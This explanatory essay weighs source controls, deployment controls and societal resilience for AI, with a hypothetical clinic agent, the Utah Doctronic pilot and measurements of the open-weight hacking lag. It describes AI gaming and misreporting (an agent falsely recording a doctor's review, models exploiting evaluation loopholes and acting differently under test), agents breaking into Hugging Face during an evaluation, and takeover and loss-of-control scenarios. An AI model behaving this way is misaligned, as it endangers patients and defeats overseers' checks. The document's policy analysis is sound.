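# Where safety controls should sit if AI capability spreads widely

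## The question and the points where a control can be applied

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that proposals for making the most capable AI safe have mostly focused on what the companies producing these files build and whom they let use it. That approach depends on there being few such companies and on the files staying where they are. What can anybody still control once almost anyone can copy and run a capable model?

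A developer is an organisation that trains a model. Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. These models are closed, and the developer can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. Open-weight models have tended to trail closed ones. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

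A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system for some purpose, such as a hospital or a fraudster. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, excluding people who use AI in personal, non-professional activity. An integrator is a firm that builds, adapts or connects an AI system for a deployer; the Act's nearest term is "downstream provider". A host is a company that runs models on its own computers for others. One firm can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

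### A clinic and its prescriptions

A hypothetical clinic has four doctors and about six thousand patients, many of whom take the same tablets for years. Renewing those prescriptions takes hours every week, so the clinic wants to use an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools and little human oversight.

The chain starts with a developer in another country that does not know the clinic exists. The developer trains a general-purpose language model on many thousands of specialised chips, tests it, teaches it to refuse some requests, and posts the weights on a public repository. An integrator in the clinic's city downloads the weights and trains the model a little further on old renewal decisions, a step called fine-tuning. It then adds standing instructions, a connection to the patient records, a list of drugs the agent may renew, a rule for passing a case to a doctor,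 and a login through which the agent can send orders to pharmacies. The integrator owns no large computers, so it rents them from a host, which runs the adapted model. The clinic tries the agent for a fortnight, puts one doctor in charge of it and switches it on.

A patient writes in because her blood-pressure tablets are running out. The agent opens her record, asks about side effects and other medicines, finds none of the warning signs it checks for, and sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy. A pharmacist reads the order, fills it and hands over the tablets.

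Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, discuss a similar case, in which a hospital buys a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals mostly with the integrator, but they argue that it also needs to know who created the model and which version it is getting, so that it can watch for announcements of faults. They also warn that a system may normally use a medical model but switch silently to a generic one when the medical one is unavailable, leaving doctors to trust the generic model's answers without knowing about the change. They say the hospital can use its contract to forbid the silent switch and require a visible warning.

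A real service comes fairly close to the invented clinic. In October 2025 Utah agreed to let a company called Doctronic use AI for twelve months to renew existing prescriptions, and the service went live in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances. Patients prove who they are and photograph the old label or bottle, and the software checks the photograph against a prescription database. It logs every decision. Orders reach the pharmacist marked as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can send any of them back to a doctor. Doctors were to check every order for the first 250 patients before it went out, every order for the next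 1,000 after it went out, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The state later tightened the first step so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the AI declined to renew, the doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. These figures are at best a first indication, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Unlike the companies in the invented case, Doctronic fills most of the roles itself. It adapts the AI, offers the service to patients and employs the doctors behind it.

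### Where a control could attach

The clinic's chain has eight places where somebody could step in.

| Point | What a control there might be | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limits on who may buy or rent large numbers of them | Governments, through export rules; chip makers; cloud companies |
| Training | Tests for dangerous abilities; leaving hazardous material out of the training data | The developer; a regulator in the developer's country |
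| Release | Keeping the weights closed, or widening access in stages | The developer; the same regulator |
| Download | Refusing to list a model, or attaching warnings to it | The repository's owner |
| Hosting | Checking who the customers are; watching for abuse; cutting off service | The host; courts and regulators where it operates |
| Integration | The drug list; limits on what the agent's login can do; tests before handover | The clinic, by contract; an inspector; an insurer |
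| Use | A doctor in charge; checks on a sample of orders; a way to switch the agent off | A medical board or health regulator; the clinic's insurer |
| Pharmacy | Marking AI orders; a pharmacist's right to refuse; an alarm on unusual volumes | The pharmacy; the body that licenses pharmacists |

Source controls apply to the training, release or supply of models and to the chips they need. Deployment controls apply to how people install, connect and use AI. Resilience is a third kind of protection. It is the ability of likely targets, and of society, to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever model caused it. The pharmacy is an example, because a pharmacist who queries a strange order does so whether it came from this agent, another agent or a forger with a stolen prescription pad. Hosting is hard to classify because a host both supplies models and runs the finished installation.

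Some of these points can disappear. For example, there is no host if the integrator runs the model on a computer in the clinic's back office. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, software for running models locally, describes how users then depend less on the big cloud companies, but influence concentrates at the places where they find, download and load models. This is why the download has its own row.

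Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Under the AI Act, though, recalling an AI *system* includes taking it out of service or disabling its use. A regulator could order that for the clinic's agent, even though the model's weights would remain on thousands of other computers.

Knowing where a control could go doesn't settle who has the authority or knowledge to apply it. Developers generally have more technical expertise and money, while integrators and deployers have a better view of the setting and of what people do with the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Authority can also be divided. In the United States, the states oversee medical professionals and the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, and a prescribing agent somewhat resembles both. Doctronic's executives regard theirs as part of the state-regulated practice of medicine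 and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the federal agency's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), an obvious candidate to supervise such a service, objected by letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Members asked the state to halt the programme, but the state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board.

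Responsibility for errors also had to be settled. In March 2026, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since listed a ban on such broad disclaimers among its contract terms. It also requires a licensed doctor's name on every order.

### The electrical chain

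Electricity also reaches its users in stages, and different parties are responsible for different stages. The power company is responsible for the generator and the line to the building, an electrician for the wiring inside, a manufacturer for the appliance, and the householder for using the appliance safely.

In the clinic example, the developer corresponds roughly to the generator, the host to the power line, the integrator to the electrician, and the clinic to the householder. The finished agent is something like an appliance, but it is also partly wiring because the integrator has built much of it on site. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer, as a power company can, but a clinic that has downloaded the weights is more like a household that has its own generator.

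Electrical safety came to depend on several kinds of measure, most of them in the middle of the chain. An installation code is a written set of rules for fitting a technology safely in a particular place. A wiring code specifies how thick a wire must be for the current it will carry, and has stricter requirements for bathrooms than for bedrooms. A code for the clinic might allow the agent's login to renew a prescription but never to change a dose. In an inspection, someone with the power to refuse approval checks the finished work against the code, preferably before anyone turns on the supply.

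Systems can change after inspection, and somebody then has to decide whether to inspect them again. The AI Act calls some of these changes "substantial modifications". These are changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the assessors approved it. Replacing the model under the clinic's agent could well count, if those requirements applied to the agent.

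Product certification is an outside body's finding that a product meets a standard, often shown by a label. It covers the product but not the conditions in which it is used, so a certified kettle can still start a fire if the wiring is bad. In the clinic example, a testing body might certify the integrator's software before any clinic installs it.

An insurance condition is a term that the policyholder must meet for the cover to hold, such as keeping a fire alarm in working order. It lets the insurer influence how a building is run without having legal power over it. In Utah, by contrast, the state imposes the requirement, obliging companies in its programme to carry malpractice cover that extends to AI or to insure themselves. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy. Insurers also worry about correlated loss, where one cause, such as a fault in a model shared by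 a thousand clinics, affects many of their customers at once.

Rules for workers take three main forms, from weakest to strongest. Registration requires people to file their names, addresses and qualifications with an agency before they start work. Certification lets anyone do the work, but a government or private body examines people who want a credential and vouches for those who pass. American car mechanics generally work under this system. Licensing makes it illegal to do certain paid work without first meeting set requirements, and most American states and localities license electricians. Certifying a person is largely unrelated to certifying a product. Whoever fitted the clinic's agent might be registered, certified, licensed or none of these.

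### Four kinds of harm

For each of these measures, it matters what kind of harm it is meant to stop. Bernardi and colleagues describe a path from development to diffusion (the model becoming available to users), use, initial harm, and wider impact. They separate use intended to cause harm from use that causes it by accident. It is also useful to distinguish accidents by who bears the loss, and unwelcome intentions by whether they belong to a person or to the model.

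Accidents that harm the deployer are the simplest case. The clinic's agent misreads a date and sends four hundred renewals twice. The pharmacies notice, nobody takes a wrong pill, and the clinic pays for two days of phone calls. The electrical equivalent is a shopkeeper whose bad wiring burns down their own shop.

Accidents can harm third parties who did not install the system and may not know it exists, as when an electrical fire spreads next door. *Recital 13* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that using a system may affect people other than its deployer. Suppose the agent renews a blood thinner for a man who has developed a stomach ulcer since his last visit, and he bleeds. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads Utah's medical board, raised this danger about the drugs on Doctronic's list.

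Deliberate misuse covers two different situations. In the first, someone might trick the clinic's agent into ordering drugs for them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and blocked unauthorised controlled drugs. In the second, someone with no connection to the clinic might download the same weights, remove the refusals and use the model to break into the clinic's computers. That person is also a deployer, and quite possibly their own integrator and host.

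The remaining kind is a model acting against its users' intentions. Suppose the integrator tuned the agent to process as many renewals as it safely could, and the agent has learned that orders go out faster when the record shows a doctor's review. It starts filling in the review field itself. The software has not malfunctioned, and neither the clinic, the integrator nor any patient wanted this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some cases of lost control need not involve a user. Testing before installation may not catch such behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

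## Three views of where controls should sit

Hardly anyone who writes about AI policy thinks that one link in the clinic's chain could deal with all four kinds of harm. Writers disagree about which link should get the money, legal powers and scarce experts first. Some would start with developers and their suppliers, others with the organisations that install and use AI, and others with the people and systems that an attacker or a faulty model might hurt.

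### Controls on developers and suppliers

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, fairly summarizes the case for source controls. On this view, AI is improving at programming and scientific research, and sooner or later it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people would try, society cannot reliably stop them today, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions, so the only answer is to keep such models from spreading. Toner accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion.

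The usual name for this policy is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons. The version Toner criticises involves tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in safeguards so that the models refuse to help with attacks.

Placing controls at the source has practical advantages. There are few leading developers, and they know more about their models than anyone else. Suppose a closed model confuses milligrams with micrograms. Its developer can correct it for every clinic at once, whereas a regulator who relied on deployers would have to find them all and hope that each one installed the fix. The developer can also review a suspicious account's past requests, as even two of the best-known critics of source controls, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, acknowledge in their newsletter article *AI safety is not a model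 property* (2024). Hundreds of requests read together reveal far more about a person's purpose than any single request does.

Some people have a deeper reason, which is that they think AI differs from every earlier technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says, "Every prior technology has complemented cognition. This one emulates it." It cites the chess master David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Arguing from past continuity works only until the continuity breaks, and the argument gives no way to predict when that will happen.

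The same author thinks the most concrete catastrophic risk is biological. A model that lowers the skill needed to design and make a pathogen can be dangerous without a will of its own. This argument concerns how bad things could get and doesn't by itself favour source controls. The author says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions can survive the criticism. The journalist Derek Thompson goes further. Because AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, he thinks the situation "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan quote and answer him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

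Some decisions also have to be made early because nobody can undo them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, put open releases and chip exports in this group. They regard Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a fairly easy case. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and other defenders got private access, found flaws in important software and repaired them. These defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, so a government that first hears of a dangerous biological model on the day of its release would not have them ready in time.

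Most safety law assumes that a product does its harm after it leaves the factory. A car with a bad brake line endangers nobody until someone drives it on a public road, so an inspector can check it just before it leaves. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) argues that advanced AI breaks this assumption in two ways, neither of which involves terrorists.

First, testers cannot yet tell from a finished model's behaviour how it will behave later. He gives examples from small systems. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it. In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, so the researcher's filter failed to catch the fast breeders. Second, a capable enough model could do damage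 while its developer is still building or testing it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or manipulating staff. In his words, "public risk from AI begins during development, not at the time of deployment".

That was fairly speculative in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Rules for customers would not have applied, since the agents were in a test rather than working for a business. Reviews before public release may miss such cases too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally.

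Toner's objection to all this concerns time. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is the most advanced at the moment. Training one keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it, and they remain conspicuous. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. However much that ability costs at first, it soon becomes cheap to reproduce. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

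Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, meaning that the AI capability needed for an attack stays the same while the resources needed to reach it fall. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become more intrusive and less effective over time.

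Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to keep expanding. Keeping a dangerous ability scarce would mean restricting open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and then perhaps licensing every release. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. The request is reasonable, but governments may not keep tightening controls, and the American government's record in 2026 is mixed. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, it banned worldwide access to Mythos in June and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month.

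Supporters of source controls have two good replies. The first is that a delay can be worth having even if it ends. Toner agrees, and favours the present arrangement, in which developers keep new frontier models private and open equivalents arrive months or years later. The second is that her objection covers only misuse. She says it does not apply to frontier targets or to the danger of AI systems taking control from people, where humanity has little experience of adapting. Someone who fears AI takeover most can accept her whole argument and still want strict oversight of the few companies at the frontier.

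### Controls on those who install and use AI

Epic, a company that makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That was an excellent clue in old records but useless for warning doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves.

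The developer made the mistake, and better testing might have caught it. But the failure didn't become clear until the system was used on real wards, and only a hospital can decide what to do about an alarm its doctors have started to ignore.

With general-purpose models the problem gets worse, because the developer doesn't know what the product is for. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are behind a link. A marketing department or an honest colleague could send much the same message. The page behind the link makes it criminal, and the model has no access to that page. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor liken the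 search for a model nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Engineers who build with AI often reach a similar view from a different starting point. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover treats a model as a component with known weaknesses, such as being unable to tell knowledge from invention, and argues that an engineer's job is to design around them. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where Snover is a fellow, quotes the essay's advice in its notice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." For the clinic, that would mean assuming that the agent will sometimes misread a record and designing the system so that a misreading cannot change a dose.

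The "factory-gate fallacy" is the belief that safety work is finished where a product is made. Many older industries have abandoned it. Cloud companies secure their data centres and leave customers to secure what they put in them. Airlines run their own safety departments, although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they relied on, even when a vendor had built them, and to have people independent of the builders challenge the results. The vendor usually doesn't know which loans depend on its model, but the bank does. Working habits also change over time. A nurse who checked every renewal in January may be checking one in five by June because the queue is long, and the developer can't see this happening.

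These precedents are good evidence that operators need their own safety staff, but much weaker evidence against control at the source. In aviation and medicine, the operator's duties came in addition to the maker's. Regulators certify an airliner's design before any airline may carry passengers in it, and they approve a drug before hospitals start reporting its side effects.

Electricity looks like a purer case. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) asks readers to imagine a government in 1900 creating a Department of Electricity, with one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. That would have been hopelessly complicated, and the industrial countries instead wrote building rules for house wiring and product rules for toasters. The article contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw every use of atomic energy, military and civilian,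 from 1946 to 1974. It says many energy analysts blame the commission and its successor for slowing the construction of nuclear power stations. But it also lists accidents, fear of nuclear war and a changing public mood as causes, so it's hard to know how much of the slowdown was due to having a single regulator.

The imaginary department is also rather easy to argue against. People who want source controls on AI mostly want someone to oversee the equivalent of the power station, not one ministry to supervise every chatbot in every shop. Governments did take charge of parts of the electricity supply, though for reasons other than preventing house fires. In 1926, for example, Britain set up a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid.

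After fatal accidents with overhead wires in New York in the 1880s, Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, said he would like to prohibit all use of alternating current, which his competitors sold. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate about open-weight models. Companies with closed models gain if governments restrict open ones, and developers of both kinds gain if safety duties fall on their customers.

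The most obvious objection to relying on deployers is that some won't follow the rules, like the attacker who downloads a model to break into the clinic. Some outputs are also harmful in any setting, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to produce. Cullen O'Keefe builds on this kind of case in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

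Those who favour deployment controls can answer that they had accidents in mind, and for accidents their case is strong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country that regulates AI use badly to suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, which gives it a reason to do better. They also recognise that this incentive could prove too weak. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms it caused, and neither the market nor regulators corrected the companies quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Rules for deployers should work much better for the uses that resemble cars, since an inspector, a court or an insurer needs to know whose system did the damage.

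### Protection around likely targets

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that phishing is best stopped where the email is received, because spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work whichever model, if any, wrote the message. They extend this argument to most misuse, and partly to models that act against their users' intentions. If a power company fixes the vulnerabilities in its network, for example, neither a criminal nor a runaway AI agent can exploit them.

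Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation because it "relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they still took decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are public, and a single technical advance that made training much cheaper could undo the scheme, leaving society with no other defenses prepared. Concentration is also dangerous because, if most software depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes all its users, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

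They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the degree that it has three features. It restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, especially when a milder alternative exists. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention doesn't need all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. On this scale they rank voluntary testing before release as low and export controls on chips as modest. Licences for every new model would rank far higher.

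The test is useful, but the part about responsibility depends on treating a developer whose model helps a criminal as more or less a bystander, and much of the dispute is about whether that is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written in 2024 that developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones.

They draw on the histories of encryption and fuzzing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into encrypted communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders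 gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were painful, recalling a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect. When a fuzzer finds a flaw, a person still has to work out how to exploit it, whereas the agents that got into Hugging Face carried out an attack themselves.

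The framework of Bernardi and colleagues is the best starting point for deciding what protection to build. They borrow a distinction from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway. For AI, adaptation means reducing the damage without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

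Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are phishing emails tailored to particular people, in order to steal files from an arms manufacturer. By the time the criminal has the model, it is too late to control its development or its spread. Three opportunities remain:

1. Avoidance comes before the harmful use and makes it harder or more costly. The manufacturer can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of reach, and a credible threat of prosecution may put the criminal off.
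2. Defence comes after the use but before the initial harm. The emails have gone out, and the aim is to make them fail. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
3. Remedy comes after the initial harm and limits what follows from it. The thief now has the files and sells them to a foreign state. If the company had planted misleading documents among them, the buyer will struggle to use what it bought.

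The same three steps apply to larger threats. For attacks on infrastructure, avoidance might include international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers. AI tools that find and patch weaknesses would be a defence, and backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid would be remedies. If an election is manipulated, the remedy of last resort is to hold it again. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and make no claim about how well they work.

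Their remaining case is a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. They suggest keeping AI out of some high-stakes roles until there is good reason to trust it, requiring human approval for certain decisions, and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. Most of these are deployment controls. In their scheme, everything that happens after a model has spread counts as adaptation, so adaptation includes much of what advocates of rules for deployers want.

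Society has to repeat a cycle of identifying and assessing the risks, working out possible responses, putting the best ones in place and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going, a narrower meaning than the everyday one of withstanding a shock. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that some AI harms may be irreversible if the response comes late.

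Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for building resilience into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be. They are protecting institutions such as the free press, building up expertise and research, and direct measures such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having a variety of regulators instead of one. These policies would help against ordinary misuse but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks a dangerous superintelligence is likely would probably reject them, regardless of the evidence about ordinary misuse such as phishing.

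This view depends on governments building resilience, but they have done little, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the official record underwhelming. The work requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small utilities to act on the warnings they receive. Restricting an AI company needs only the executive branch, and it has the moral appeal of placing the burden on the company. Kapoor and Narayanan understand why that is tempting but still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking. That may be the right aim, but success isn't assured, and a country whose government can't organise defences won't be any safer for having declined to restrict models. They also conceded in 2024 that defences of this kind "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone has to learn that a convincing video may be fake.

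Biology is the hardest test. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that perfect resilience to pathogens would be expensive, slow and nearly impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information, and that governments can act on those requirements now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their reply is persuasive about materials, which no model can supply over the internet, but less so about skill, because one fear is that a model could coach a beginner through laboratory work.

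### How the views combine

Once they get to recommendations, most of these writers borrow from one another.

| Source | Main emphasis | What else they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Resilience | Voluntary testing before release, to give defenders time |
| Toner | Resilience, built before an ability spreads | Short delays to open releases; chip controls aimed at the frontier |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Adaptation, as a complement to source controls | Gradual release of new models; testing by developers and outsiders |
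| Korzekwa | Risks that arise during development | Product-style safety rules as one part of a wider system |
| Leicht and Phillips-Robins | A government able to test models, open ones included | Biological defences prepared early; some limits on chip exports |

Toner explains most clearly how these measures could work together. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can obtain it. Defenders can use this time to prepare for an ability that attackers don't yet have. Source controls lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasting does so by making it start earlier, but only the defensive work done during the buffer leaves people safer afterwards. She warns that very fast progress could make the buffer too short to be useful.

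People with opposite expectations of AI agree on some controls. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a decade. According to a published abstract of the article, both sides supported transparency from developers, independent audits and monitoring for AI systems that improve themselves in secret. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, which is a rule for deployers.

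### Where the disagreement lies

Agreement on a list of measures leaves the priorities open. Those depend on a few cruxes, questions whose answers ought to change people's minds.

The value of source controls depends on whether the capability lag is longer than the time defenders need. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a lag of roughly six months, which is long enough to patch a browser but far too short to rebuild a country's stock of protective equipment. The same control could therefore be useful against hackers but nearly useless against a pandemic. Alexander thinks six months' warning would limit the danger of a takeover by open-weight models if the closed ones were under control, but he adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

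People also disagree about whether electricity is a fair precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor use it mostly to show that new technologies spread slowly. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work. That economic history is little evidence of whether wiring rules prevented fires or whether similar rules would make AI safer. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2026, don't have to reorganise a company first. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being inspected, which wiring does not. Still, giving an agent far more access than its job requires is bad workmanship,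 comparable to faults an electrician would recognise in wiring.

The precedent includes several mechanisms, and AI might meet the conditions for some but not others. An installation code needs requirements that somebody can check. Product certification assumes that the product won't change after it is tested. Insurers can act as private regulators of AI, as some people hope, only if they can estimate the losses and survive them. Licensing makes sense only if there is a settled body of skill to examine.

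Rules for deployers miss some harms altogether. A criminal running a downloaded model at home will not submit to inspection, and a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own computers has not reached a deployer yet. If most of the danger comes from such cases, good rules for clinics and banks would still prevent many accidents but leave the worst outcomes about as likely as before. The Spectator Australia article, which argues that governments should update their existing rules for each industry instead of creating a single AI agency, concedes that it will have been wrong if machines "from trucks to toasters" ever join a war against humanity.

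## How long capability can be held back at the source

Testers have measured the capability lag best for hacking, where open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed ones.

### The lag in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in these skills came in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

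The main test consists of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a website. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allowed a comparison with older models. Each model got five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each (the word fragments that models read and write).

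GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on hacking tasks of every difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models at hacking four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must break into by itself. The range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Combining the results from the tasks and the range, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight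 models from January to September 2025.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. An attacker who expects to fail often may care more about V4-Pro's low price than about the five-month gap.

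AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them. It trusts the range results less than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges, and because a model could stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't stick to a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests don't measure ability in biology or other fields. The short-task result, at least, has outside support, since CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

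In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had ever seen. AISI would not predict whether open-weight models could repeat them.

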